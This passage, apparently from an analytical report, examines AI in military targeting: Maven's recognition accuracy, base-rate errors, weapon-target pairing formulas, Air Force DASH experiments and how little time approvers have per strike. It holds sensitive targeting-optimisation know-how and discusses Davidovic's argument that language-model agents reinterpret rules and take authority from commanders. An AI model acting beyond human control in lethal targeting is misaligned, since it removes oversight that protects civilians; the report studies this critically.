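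"Maven" can therefore mean either the image-recognition models or the Maven Smart System. NGA has run the models since 2023, and their detections go to many military tools. The Maven Smart System is one of those tools, and it also takes in radar, intercepted signals, documents and other feeds, including the 179 sources in the Middle East command mentioned earlier. It displays a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst is supposed to check the label.

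By early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven licences, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, and NATO had its own version. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users (Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). A Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access again on 1 October (Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). These user counts include people who use Maven for other work, so they don't show how many propose targets.

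Language models were added later, in late 2024, when Palantir began to offer Anthropic's Claude on classified networks and the Maven Smart System used it for its language tools. CSIS describes one tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads, another for building assistants with access to military data and software, and a third for making small programs without writing code. A former Maven technology chief at NGA said language models can also take in thousands of detections from the image models and find patterns over time. According to Manson, language models speed up the steps around finding targets in pictures but don't find the targets themselves. After a dispute with Anthropic, covered in a later section, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

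### The accuracy figures

Few accuracy figures for Maven's recognition models are public, and most are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80 per cent accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and buildings, a week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. Kraus says more than half of the detections were wrong in Maven's early use in Somalia. According to figures published in 2024, Maven scored about 60 per cent in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps.

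Performance also depended heavily on location. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, snow and tanks that had lost their turrets confused the algorithms. Engineers gathered new pictures and retrained them, sometimes overnight. Even so, *The world this wiki*, a second-hand summary, gives a figure of about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, which would be 1,000 over an area 10 kilometres by 10. At sea, spray on a drone boat's lens could make an algorithm lose the ship it was tracking.

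These numbers don't all measure the same thing. A program can find 80 per cent of the vehicles in a scene and still be wrong in most of its detections if it also marks many rocks and sheds as vehicles. When someone quotes an "accuracy", a commander most needs to know which measure it refers to.

Recognition software in general has improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven's models probably have too. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with improving accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figure, test conditions or type of object. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth gave a figure for speed, saying that the delay in running the models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. He also announced that NGA had accredited two models under a new scheme for checking reliability. This is a useful start, but a model can pass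 such a check and still do badly when objects appear against a different background. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, is more cautious, noting that algorithms can beat people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

### Twenty launchers among a thousand vehicles

Even a good recognition program can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if what it is looking for is rare. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles are on the roads along the coast and 20 of them are launchers. A program finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It raises

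20 × 0.90 = 18 true alarms and 980 × 0.05 = 49 false ones.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27 per cent, are launchers. Without other information, an officer who sees a box marked "launcher" is therefore more likely to be looking at a harmless vehicle.

If a second sensor has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it also flags 90 per cent of the 18 launchers and 5 per cent of the 49 false alarms. Counting only the vehicles that both sensors flag leaves about 16 launchers and between two and three other vehicles, so 87 per cent of the joint alarms are right. However, the force now misses almost four of the 20 launchers instead of two.

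This large gain depends on the two sensors making errors independently. Suppose half of the 49 falsely flagged vehicles carry pipes under netting, and both sensors flag all of them as launchers. About 26 false alarms then remain after the second check, and only 39 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct. If the second sensor repeats every false alarm of the first, the check lowers the share of correct alarms, because it removes some real launchers and no false alarms.

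| Check | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| Two sensors, half the false alarms shared | 16.2 | 25.7 | 39% |
| Two sensors, all false alarms shared | 16.2 | 49 | 25% |

Different sources can share the same error. Two programs may have learned from the same pictures, or two analysts may rely on the same outdated file. One report can arrive by two routes and look like two. Thirty frames of video from the same angle aren't 30 independent observations either. An officer who reads "three sources agree" therefore needs to know whether all three could be wrong for the same reason, which a count of sources on a screen doesn't show.

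The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how many of the vehicles are launchers. If only two of the 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the same program with the same error rates is right in fewer than 4 per cent of its alarms. A score from a test range is therefore not the chance that a vehicle flagged on a particular road is a launcher. To work out that chance, somebody also has to use intelligence about the area to estimate how common launchers are there.

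### Judgements that become settings

Analysts used to make some of these judgements case by case. In a system such as Maven, many of them are built into settings that somebody chooses in advance or patterns that a model learns in training.

One setting is the minimum score an object needs to appear on the officer's screen. The vehicle on the coast appears if the threshold is 75 per cent but not if it is 85 per cent, in which case a launcher may go unseen. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers but also shows tired people more pipe lorries. The right balance depends on what the launchers threaten and who lives nearby, so choosing the threshold is partly a moral decision, even if an engineer makes it months earlier. Pierson finds that US forces have little doctrine on how to handle such scores.

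The software also needs a way to weigh conflicting sources. If a three-year-old file describes the road as a launcher route and last night's drone video shows pipes, a person would probably trust the video and ask how old the file was. A program will do the same only if its designers made it consider a record's age or its training happened to produce that result.

Material the officer never sees is the hardest to check. Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day and said NGA uses AI to help sift them. At ten seconds each, one million detections would take about 350 analysts a full eight-hour shift to review. Most detections must therefore never get a careful look, and software plays a large part in choosing which ones do. The officer has no reason to ask about the rest, as with records hidden by secrecy rules.

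Manson found that the team behind the Maven Smart System counted six points in the decision process where people were involved. In 2023 and 2024, the software was taking over at three of them, and at one a person was moving into a supervisory role. People still made the final decision to strike. A review of Manson's book in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, rightly argues that human designers and users choose the settings on AI-supported weapons, so somebody can still answer for them. But the person who chose a setting, such as a threshold, has probably never heard of the particular vehicle an officer is looking at, and the officer may not know what the setting is.

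### Davidovic's argument about agents

Settings stay where people put them, but Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argued in April 2026 that this is no longer true when software is built on language models. Davidovic was writing about *agents*, which are language models connected to tools and a memory. An agent plans steps towards a goal, carries them out, checks the results and repeats until it reaches the goal. A commander could tell an agent in plain words that a hostage may be in one of several trucks. The agent could then search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes, though nobody had programmed it to look for hostages.

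Davidovic names four features that make agents useful for data fusion, and argues that each also takes something from the people in charge:

- **Initiative.** The agent can send a sensor to look again, or go ahead without asking anyone. If its memory holds a case in which shade changed a vehicle's colour, it might accept a lower confidence level this time. Even where engineers have written a rule about when to ask a person, the language model may have to interpret the rule.
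- **Interpretation.** It can compare a drone's video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and treat the mismatch as a clue. How it reached that reading may be hard to reconstruct.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as things change, so the commander's intention reaches the sensors in the agent's version.
- **Dynamic memory.** It may rate a quiet area as dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush. Two cases that look identical to an officer can then get different treatment, and the officer can't easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

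Davidovic concludes that two kinds of authority pass to the software, the power to make morally and legally significant choices and the responsibility for forming the beliefs behind them. Davidovic also argues that, at a minimum, human judgement should help explain why a force hit one target and not another. Most of that explanation usually lies in the data used to identify the target. If a software agent selected and interpreted the data, a person's approval of the strike explains little about the choice of target, and Davidovic calls such approval "window-dressing".

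A comparison with a court case supports this. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence that a suspect owned the right type of gun and that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene, but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the charge. Most people would say the wrongful charge resulted more from the missing video than from the prosecutor's signature.

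Davidovic considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but replies that an agent which rewrites its own plan puts too much distance between their intentions and the result. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic takes this more seriously, but expects the volume and speed of the work to require a second AI system to supervise the agent, so people would be judging whether the software was working properly rather than whether the vehicle was a launcher. The third is that a person still makes the final decision, which Davidovic answers with the example of the prosecutor.

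The court comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. Commanders have always depended on what their staff chose to pass on, and most people would still say that they exercised judgement. Davidovic could reply that a human analyst weighed the evidence in those cases, and that the commander could question the analyst. Davidovic is probably right if the officer receives only the agent's summary. But an officer who can open the original video and see which reports the agent set aside, and who has time to do both, can still base the decision on their own assessment.

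How far this applies to current systems is uncertain. The paper's main example is Lattice, a command system from Anduril, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its centre. Maven is somewhat closer to this design. In a Palantir example from March 2026, described by CSIS, an agent received drone detections and suggested possible next steps. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents at every stage "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so Davidovic's concern is at least about something the US military intends to build.

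Davidovic regards a ban as unrealistic. The paper instead recommends better testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and some controls that no language model interprets. In the coastal case, ordinary code could block any nomination within 500 metres of a house until a named analyst had watched the original video. The agent could still search, but it could not reinterpret that rule.

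### The case for the software

The best argument for these tools is that without them, often nobody would look at the data. CSIS reports that in 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. If a program flags 67 of 1,000 vehicles, 49 of them wrongly, analysts still have far fewer to check, and they can study those 67 properly if commanders give them the time. Pierson compares this with radiology, where software reviews a scan first and a doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis.

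Language models could also help by searching old reports for names the night shift doesn't recognize, such as a pipeline company's. But they also make things up. People who work with them told Manson that checks can control this fairly well, and Manson thinks it needs continual testing (NPR interview by Burnett and Kelly, 2026). Software can also leave better records than a telephone call does. Maven tags each piece of data, so investigators could in principle trace a target nomination back to its sources.

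Some supporters argue that better recognition would have saved lives. The US military did not use Maven in a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, and a member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had received the technology sooner. Software might have picked out civilians whom the crew missed, but nobody can test that now. Kraus warns that easier targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk. If software halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but commanders ordered three times as many strikes, the number of wrong targets hit would rise by half.

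## How software picks a weapon and sends the order

Once the vehicle near the coast is on the list of proposed targets, it competes with other targets for a limited number of weapons. *Weapon-target pairing* means choosing which available weapon should attack which target. A small staff can do this by hand when there are only a few weapons and targets. Software scores possible plans and searches for the one with the best score.

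### The pairing formula

The score usually comes from a formula that is a classic of operations research, the mathematics of allocating scarce resources. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, apply it to air defence, and Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, applies it to guarding important sites. With V for value, it reads:

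minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is how much the attacker values destroying target *i*, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon *j* would destroy it. The plan is the set of x values, where xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon *j* goes to target *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Since 1 − p is the chance that a target survives one weapon, multiplying these terms (Π) gives its chance of surviving every weapon sent against it. Multiplying each target's chance of survival by its value and adding the results (Σ) gives the total value the attacker expects to leave standing, and the best plan is the one with the lowest total.

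Each extra weapon fired at the same target achieves less, because the target's chances of surviving each one multiply. One weapon with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the target leaves it a 20 per cent chance of survival, and a second cuts that to 4 per cent. The second weapon would often achieve more against another target. Multiplying the chances assumes that the weapons fail independently, which is wrong if both are flying to the same mistaken coordinates.

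### Two weapons and two targets

Suppose target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 6. Weapon 1 has a 0.8 chance of destroying A and a 0.7 chance of destroying B. Weapon 2 has chances of 0.6 and 0.2. If both weapons must be used, there are four possible plans. The table gives each plan's total expected surviving value, first with B worth 6 and then with B worth 3.

| Plan | B worth 6 | B worth 3 |
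|---|---|---|
| Weapon 2 to A, weapon 1 to B | 4 + 1.8 = **5.8** | 4 + 0.9 = 4.9 |
| Both to A | 0.8 + 6 = 6.8 | 0.8 + 3 = **3.8** |
| Weapon 1 to A, weapon 2 to B | 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 | 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 |
| Both to B | 10 + 1.44 = 11.44 | 10 + 0.72 = 10.72 |

With B worth 6, the best plan sends weapon 2, the weaker one, to A, the more valuable target. A hurried officer might well do the opposite, since weapon 1 against A is the best single pairing. But that leaves weapon 2 for B, where it is nearly useless, and the total rises to 6.8. Software is good at avoiding this kind of mistake.

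If B is worth only 3, the software assigns both weapons to A and none to B, even though the weapons and targets are the same. The plan changes when B's value falls below about 4.6, so whoever set B's value has already made part of the decision. If B is the vehicle on the coast, the approving officer sees a plan to attack it when the settings file values it at 5, but not at 4.

Commanders can set target values through their list of priorities, perhaps a week earlier. In air defence, software may set some of these values. Pytlak and colleagues describe models that classify an approaching object and infer its intent from its path, its history and its distance from the defended area. Another step then selects the most threatening objects before the pairing starts.

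The basic formula also leaves out doubt about what the target is. The p for the vehicle is the chance of destroying it, whether it turns out to be a launcher or a lorry. A programmer could allow for this doubt by discounting the value. If a launcher is worth 10 and the vehicle has a 27 per cent chance of being one (the figure for a single sensor's alarm in the earlier example), its expected value is 2.7. This is an improvement, but it still counts destroying a pipe lorry as zero, or at worst as a wasted missile, when it should count as a harm.

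### Why software settles for approximate answers

Two weapons can be assigned to two targets in four ways. Twenty weapons can be assigned to twenty targets in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need over three billion years to check them all. Good algorithms skip nearly all of these plans, but they aren't guaranteed to always skip enough. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014), a paper on a related allocation problem, credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with showing that weapon-target pairing is at least weakly *NP-complete*. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that finds the best plan quickly in every large case.

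Researchers therefore mostly use *heuristics*, which search for a good plan without proving that it is the best. Some imitate evolution by starting with random plans, keeping the better ones, combining them and repeating the process. Others imitate the behaviour of bees or shoals of fish.

Exact methods have recently improved much for lists of targets that don't change. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) handled 10,000 targets and 10,000 weapons on a laptop, and took seconds to find exact solutions to problems that had previously taken hours. Their method considers groups of weapons that might attack one target together. It starts with a few groups and adds another only if it could lower the total.

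Real target lists change because new targets appear and some of the old ones survive the first shots. A force may therefore fire, look at the results and fire again. A perfect plan would have to cover every combination of surviving targets, and 100 targets have about 10³⁰ combinations. Pytlak and colleagues instead have the software plan several rounds ahead, carry out only the first, and plan again with the new information. They report that this works well in their numerical tests.

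I doubt that the approximation matters much for human judgement.

A wrong value for B can do more harm than choosing a plan that scores 1 per cent below the best one, because it can send a missile to the wrong place.

### Ranking four units against one vehicle

Maven also ranks the weapons that might be used against a target, as Klare reported from the war with Iran. Little is public about how it scores them, but the coastal case shows which factors such a ranking has to account for.

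Suppose the vehicle is equally likely to leave at any moment in the next 20 minutes. The chance that a weapon destroys it is then the chance that it is still there when the weapon arrives, multiplied by the chance that the weapon destroys it if it is still there. The figures are again invented.

| Unit | Minutes to impact | Vehicle still there | Destroyed if there | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
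| Rocket battery | 4 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Fighter | 8 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Ship | 10 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Submarine | 30 | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The rocket battery ranks first by two percentage points, which is less than the likely error in any of these estimates, but a ranked list doesn't show how small that margin is. The ranking also doesn't account for the fact that the fighter's pilot is the only person in the four crews who could look at the netting before firing. If a commander wants a last human look to count, somebody has to include it in the score or overrule the list.

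### Civilian harm as a bar, a cost or nothing

The standard formula has no term for civilian harm. Programmers can add one in two main ways, and the choice can change the plan.

In the earlier example with two targets, where B is worth 6, suppose that B stands near houses and weapon 1 has a large warhead. If the software ignores civilian harm, it assigns weapon 1 to B and the total is 5.8. If that pairing is forbidden, the best remaining plans score 6.8, so protecting the houses leaves the attacker one point worse off. The software could instead add a penalty to any plan that uses weapon 1 on B. It would then still choose that pairing if the penalty were less than 1, but not if it were more than 1.

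Norkin adds penalties of this type for the price of each weapon fired and sets firm limits, such as a minimum chance of destroying a particular target. Harm to civilians could be included in the same way, but the penalty would have to depend on the target's surroundings as well as the weapon.

If harm is only a penalty in the score, a valuable enough target can outweigh any amount of it. If B's value doubles to 12, the penalty has to exceed 4 before the plan changes. Someone also has to decide how many points a family is worth, and the law doesn't provide a number. A fixed limit on harm avoids that trade-off, but the software then ignores any harm below the limit and might endanger several people to gain a tenth of a point. Using both, with a penalty for any harm and a limit that rules out the worst, would come closer to the legal duties of precaution and proportionality.

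It is hard to tell which of these approaches real systems use. Under US procedure, an analyst estimates collateral damage before a commander approves a strike, so someone would still check for civilian harm even if the pairing software ignored it. But the analyst would check only the option at the top of the list, and could miss a smaller warhead, perhaps ranked ninth, that would spare the houses.

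### The DASH experiments

The best public evidence on pairing software comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week experiment in Las Vegas, software developers work beside *battle managers*, the people who direct aircraft and weapons from a control post. The Air Force then compares how crews perform in simulated combat with and without the new tools.

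The first DASH sprint, in April 2025, tested the step before pairing weapons with targets. Its tools suggested which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, and these could include rescue or resupply as well as attack. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the machines made about the same number of errors as people. The developers had to keep the tools' recommendations within limits such as the rules of engagement, which is the closest the public accounts come to describing a firm restriction on the software. The crews worked through similar scenarios first without the tools and then with them, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

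DASH 2, held that summer, tested weapon-target pairing, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". Six companies and one military team built tools for it. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times more options than crews without them. Two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need nearly 17 hours to read one company's output, so in practice the software also has to choose the few that people see.

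Henley describes the tools' accuracy as on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind DASH, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude says software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were subtle. For example, Claude told The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day.

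In the formula's terms, the tool has the wrong *p*. Its figure is right for clear skies but far too high for the actual weather, and all its later calculations, though arithmetically correct, rely on that figure. The general blamed the two-week deadline and expected later versions to include such factors. Henley gives some support for this, reporting that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90.

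In DASH 3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete plans, including the tankers, jamming and reconnaissance that a strike needs. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans and 48 per cent of the humans' plans viable and tactically valid.

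That gap is probably wider than it would be in a real operations centre. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force scored its own experiment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* gives more reasons for caution, most of them from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work. The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, and people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could read them.

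A wartime staff would know its own weapons better than that, and its data would be messier. But remembering 20 pages of tables under pressure is part of the job, and software is clearly better at it.

The weather is a bigger gap in the test. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The 97 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud. A "viable and tactically valid" plan can also have enough fuel, a safe route and the right missile but still destroy something the crew has misidentified, such as a lorry carrying pipes. Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routing among the things the tools considered. "Risk" might include risk to civilians, but the account doesn't specify this.

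Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps towards an order a unit can carry out.

### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three of those steps in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces. The tools came from different developers, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one officer, Captain Adam Sochia, estimates that the crew could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund says that early trends showed much faster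 decisions, but that analysis of the data was still under way.

Linking tools also links their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 per cent of cases.

A person who checks the result between steps can stop an early mistake from spreading, but those checks take up much of the time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-network programmes, suggested a compromise of keeping each use of AI narrow enough that an experienced officer can still sense what the answer should look like. This seems sensible, though it is harder to do with a chain of three tools that covers air, space, cyber, sea and land.

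Ohlund aims to give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". Staff officers have always prepared such menus, and a good one is useful. But the commander chooses from the options on the menu, and with hundreds of options per problem, the software can leave out far more than a staff officer ever could.

A further DASH in July 2026 included real-time changes to the rules of engagement, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. The account gives no performance figures, although this test matters for civilians. If a commander at noon forbids strikes within 500 metres of houses, a tool still using the morning's rules at 12:05 will recommend the same rocket battery as before.

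### From approval to launch

After a commander approves a pairing, someone traditionally reads the target's position to the crew over the radio, and the crew reads it back. This is slower than sending data, but it lets either side ask a question.

Software can now send the order itself. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, a 2026 article for the defence publisher Janes, describes how the Palantir software behind Maven connects the sensor to the weapon after a person approves a target. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

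In an example a Palantir representative gave Janes, the software sends a Link 16 message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, which prepares the weapon for launch. The pilot then only has to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The representative presented this as part of an automated strike "that works". This description comes from the company that sells the software, but nothing in it needs new technology, because Link 16 already has a message for assigning an aircraft a target.

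In this example, one person still approves the strike and another, the pilot, releases the missile. The pilot can make a second judgement, and refuse, if there is a camera to point at the vehicle and a minute to use it. With only a symbol marked *hostile* and a missile ready to fire, the pilot can judge little except whether the aircraft is in the right place. There is also a risk that the approver expects the pilot to take a last look while the pilot assumes headquarters has already checked.

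Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a human stays in the loop and that the system can adapt, within the law, to how far a military "wants to automate targeting". Janes understands that some European forces are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically. The number of people who handle an order after approval is therefore largely a setting that the customer chooses.

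Automation could give people more time to think. If sending the order by voice takes three minutes and the software does it in a few seconds, the commander on the coast could spend two of the saved minutes on flying the drone round for a second angle, and the rockets would still arrive sooner than before. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, hoped for something like this. He told Henley that AI would free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". But the commander could also use those minutes to approve another strike. The software doesn't determine how the time is used, and most of the published measures of success are of speed and the number of options.

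Faster transmission also leaves less time to call off a strike. During a three-minute radio exchange, an analyst who sees a family walking back to the houses can interrupt. If the order reaches the rocket battery in seconds and the crew fires at once, the rockets may already be in the air, and a message to stop will arrive too late unless they can be diverted in flight.

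## What the person who approves can check, and which errors are caught

Once the rocket battery is ranked first, the request to strike the vehicle near the coast goes to someone with the authority to approve it. By then, other people and several programs have found the vehicle, classified it as a launcher and matched it to a weapon. The approver is often the last person who can stop the strike before the order goes out.

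### What is on the screen

Public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System give a rough idea of the steps. According to CSIS, the user selects an object the software has detected, sees which nearby units could strike it, and compares those units by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* compares targeting with Maven to targeting in earlier wars in the Middle East, when F-16 pilots could circle for hours waiting for the air commander's permission to release a weapon. Meanwhile, analysts went through drone video, satellite pictures and maps, and other staff looked for aircraft and tankers. Much of that wait was wasted on moving data between systems by hand, but it also gave people time to notice details such as the ends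 of pipes under netting.

The person who clicks to approve a request may not be the person with the authority to approve it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, describes a digital workflow that runs from the analysts who review highlighted images, through the chain of command that approves the request, to the firing unit. The software adapts each screen to the user's role and security clearance, so a commander may approve a request from a summary of what an analyst saw in full.

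For the vehicle on the coast, the approver might see a yellow box, the word "launcher", a score of 80 per cent, the distance to the houses, a collateral damage estimate and the ranking of the four units. The approver can easily check some of the information behind these by opening the drone's video, looking at the date on the intelligence file or phoning the analyst. It is much harder to check whether the software merged a tractor's radar report into the track, and probably nobody in the operations centre could find out within 20 minutes whether the training pictures included pipe lorries under netting.

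### What a refusal involves

Admiral Cooper has promised that humans will make the final decisions on "what not to shoot" as well as what to shoot. Army leaders also count dismissing a target as a decision, according to Probasco. An approver with doubts about the vehicle could, for example, ask for a second angle or tell the drone crew to keep watching, without removing it from the list. These options use up some of the 20 minutes and require somebody to look at the vehicle again, while approval takes a few clicks and no further thought.

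People may also fear blame. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which should make officers readier to refuse. But in this case, the officer may have more to fear from refusing. If the vehicle turns out to be a launcher and hits a ship, everyone will soon know who let it go. If the rockets destroy a lorry carrying pipes, the drone's camera will show a long, burnt-out vehicle, as it would if they had destroyed a launcher. Unless somebody goes to the site or the driver's family complains, the officer may never learn of the mistake.

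### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. A day has 86,400 seconds. If one person had approved 1,000 strikes without sleeping or eating, each would have received

86,400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds.

The person who approves has time to watch a minute of the drone's video and check the date on a file, but not to get a second angle by flying the drone round, which takes 2 minutes in the coastal case.

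One person did not approve everything, of course, so it helps to know how many people share such work. The best-known staffing figures come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, starting with simple simulations and building up to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the team that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people worked round the clock on 1,000 targets, they would have

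20 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 29 person-minutes for each.

With 2,000 people, the figure is

2,000 × 24 ÷ 1,000 = 48 person-hours.

The 29 minutes cover all of the cell's work on a target, from the first look at an image to the damage check, so only part of that time is available for approval. The figure is also based on all 20 people working around the clock. If 20 is the whole staff and they work 12-hour shifts, the time per target falls to about 14 minutes.

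The staffing figure in these sums comes from an exercise by an Army corps using mostly artillery and missiles, while the 1,000 targets come from the opening of the Iran war, which a much larger headquarters ran. Central Command may well have had hundreds of people reviewing targets that day. The 29 minutes is therefore the attention that would be available for each target if a force fought at the pace of the Iran war with the staff of the exercise, not an estimate of what any Iranian target received.

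Army leaders want to go faster still, and Probasco describes their goal as 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of combined work per decision, and a single approver would have 3.6 seconds. Sandboxx reports that Maven can already nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Nominating targets that fast is different from helping people make 1,000 good decisions, and may even make those decisions harder.

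Other parts of the process have sped up too. An officer told C4ISRNet in 2024 that soldiers in Scarlet Dragon could pass on a target in under a minute. The pace can also stay high after the first day of a war. Ukraine's software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*.

### What the 20 people did, and when

The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 appears in almost every account of Maven, but the accounts disagree about its date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 2022, while CSIS refers to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Probasco's team did its interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and published in August 2024. The confusion probably arises partly because Scarlet Dragon is a series of exercises. The corps started it in late 2020 and had held at least ten rounds by the time Army Times published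 *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The series was still running in August 2026, when soldiers used it to test sensors for detecting drones (Hocson, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*).

The claim has also changed as others have repeated it. Probasco compared numbers of staff, but Kahn and colleagues write that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Chad Wahlquist, Palantir's chief architect for Maven, describes a reduction from 2,000 intelligence officers to 20, though the original figure was for the whole staff of the cell.

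The published comparison, in which 20 people kept up with the work of 2,000, doesn't include an error rate, so a commander can't tell from it whether the 20 noticed as many mistakes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". This is plausible for the hours that analysts used to spend retyping coordinates, and Probasco points out that the old manual process also left plenty of room for error.

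### Targets vetted before the war

Defenders of this pace can fairly reply that the 86 seconds come at the end of a much longer process. Many targets on the first day of a planned war are radars, headquarters and missile stores that don't move, and planners may have studied them for months. Even ordinary air strikes go through the 72-hour cycle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. In these cases, the approver mostly has to confirm that nothing has changed.

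Preparing targets in advance can leave the approver much more time for new ones. Suppose staff have already prepared 900 of the 1,000 targets, and each needs only a 30-second final check. Those checks take one approver seven and a half hours. The other 16 and a half hours of the day go to the 100 new targets, which get almost ten minutes each.

The published total doesn't separate prepared targets from new ones, so nobody outside the military can do this calculation with real numbers. The reply also gets weaker as a war goes on, because the force uses up its prepared list and must find more of its targets while fighting. Even a careful review can go out of date while the target sits on the list, a danger that matters in the case of the school in Minab, which a later section traces. A 30-second check will catch an outdated review only if the screen shows how old the review is or the approver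 thinks to ask.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

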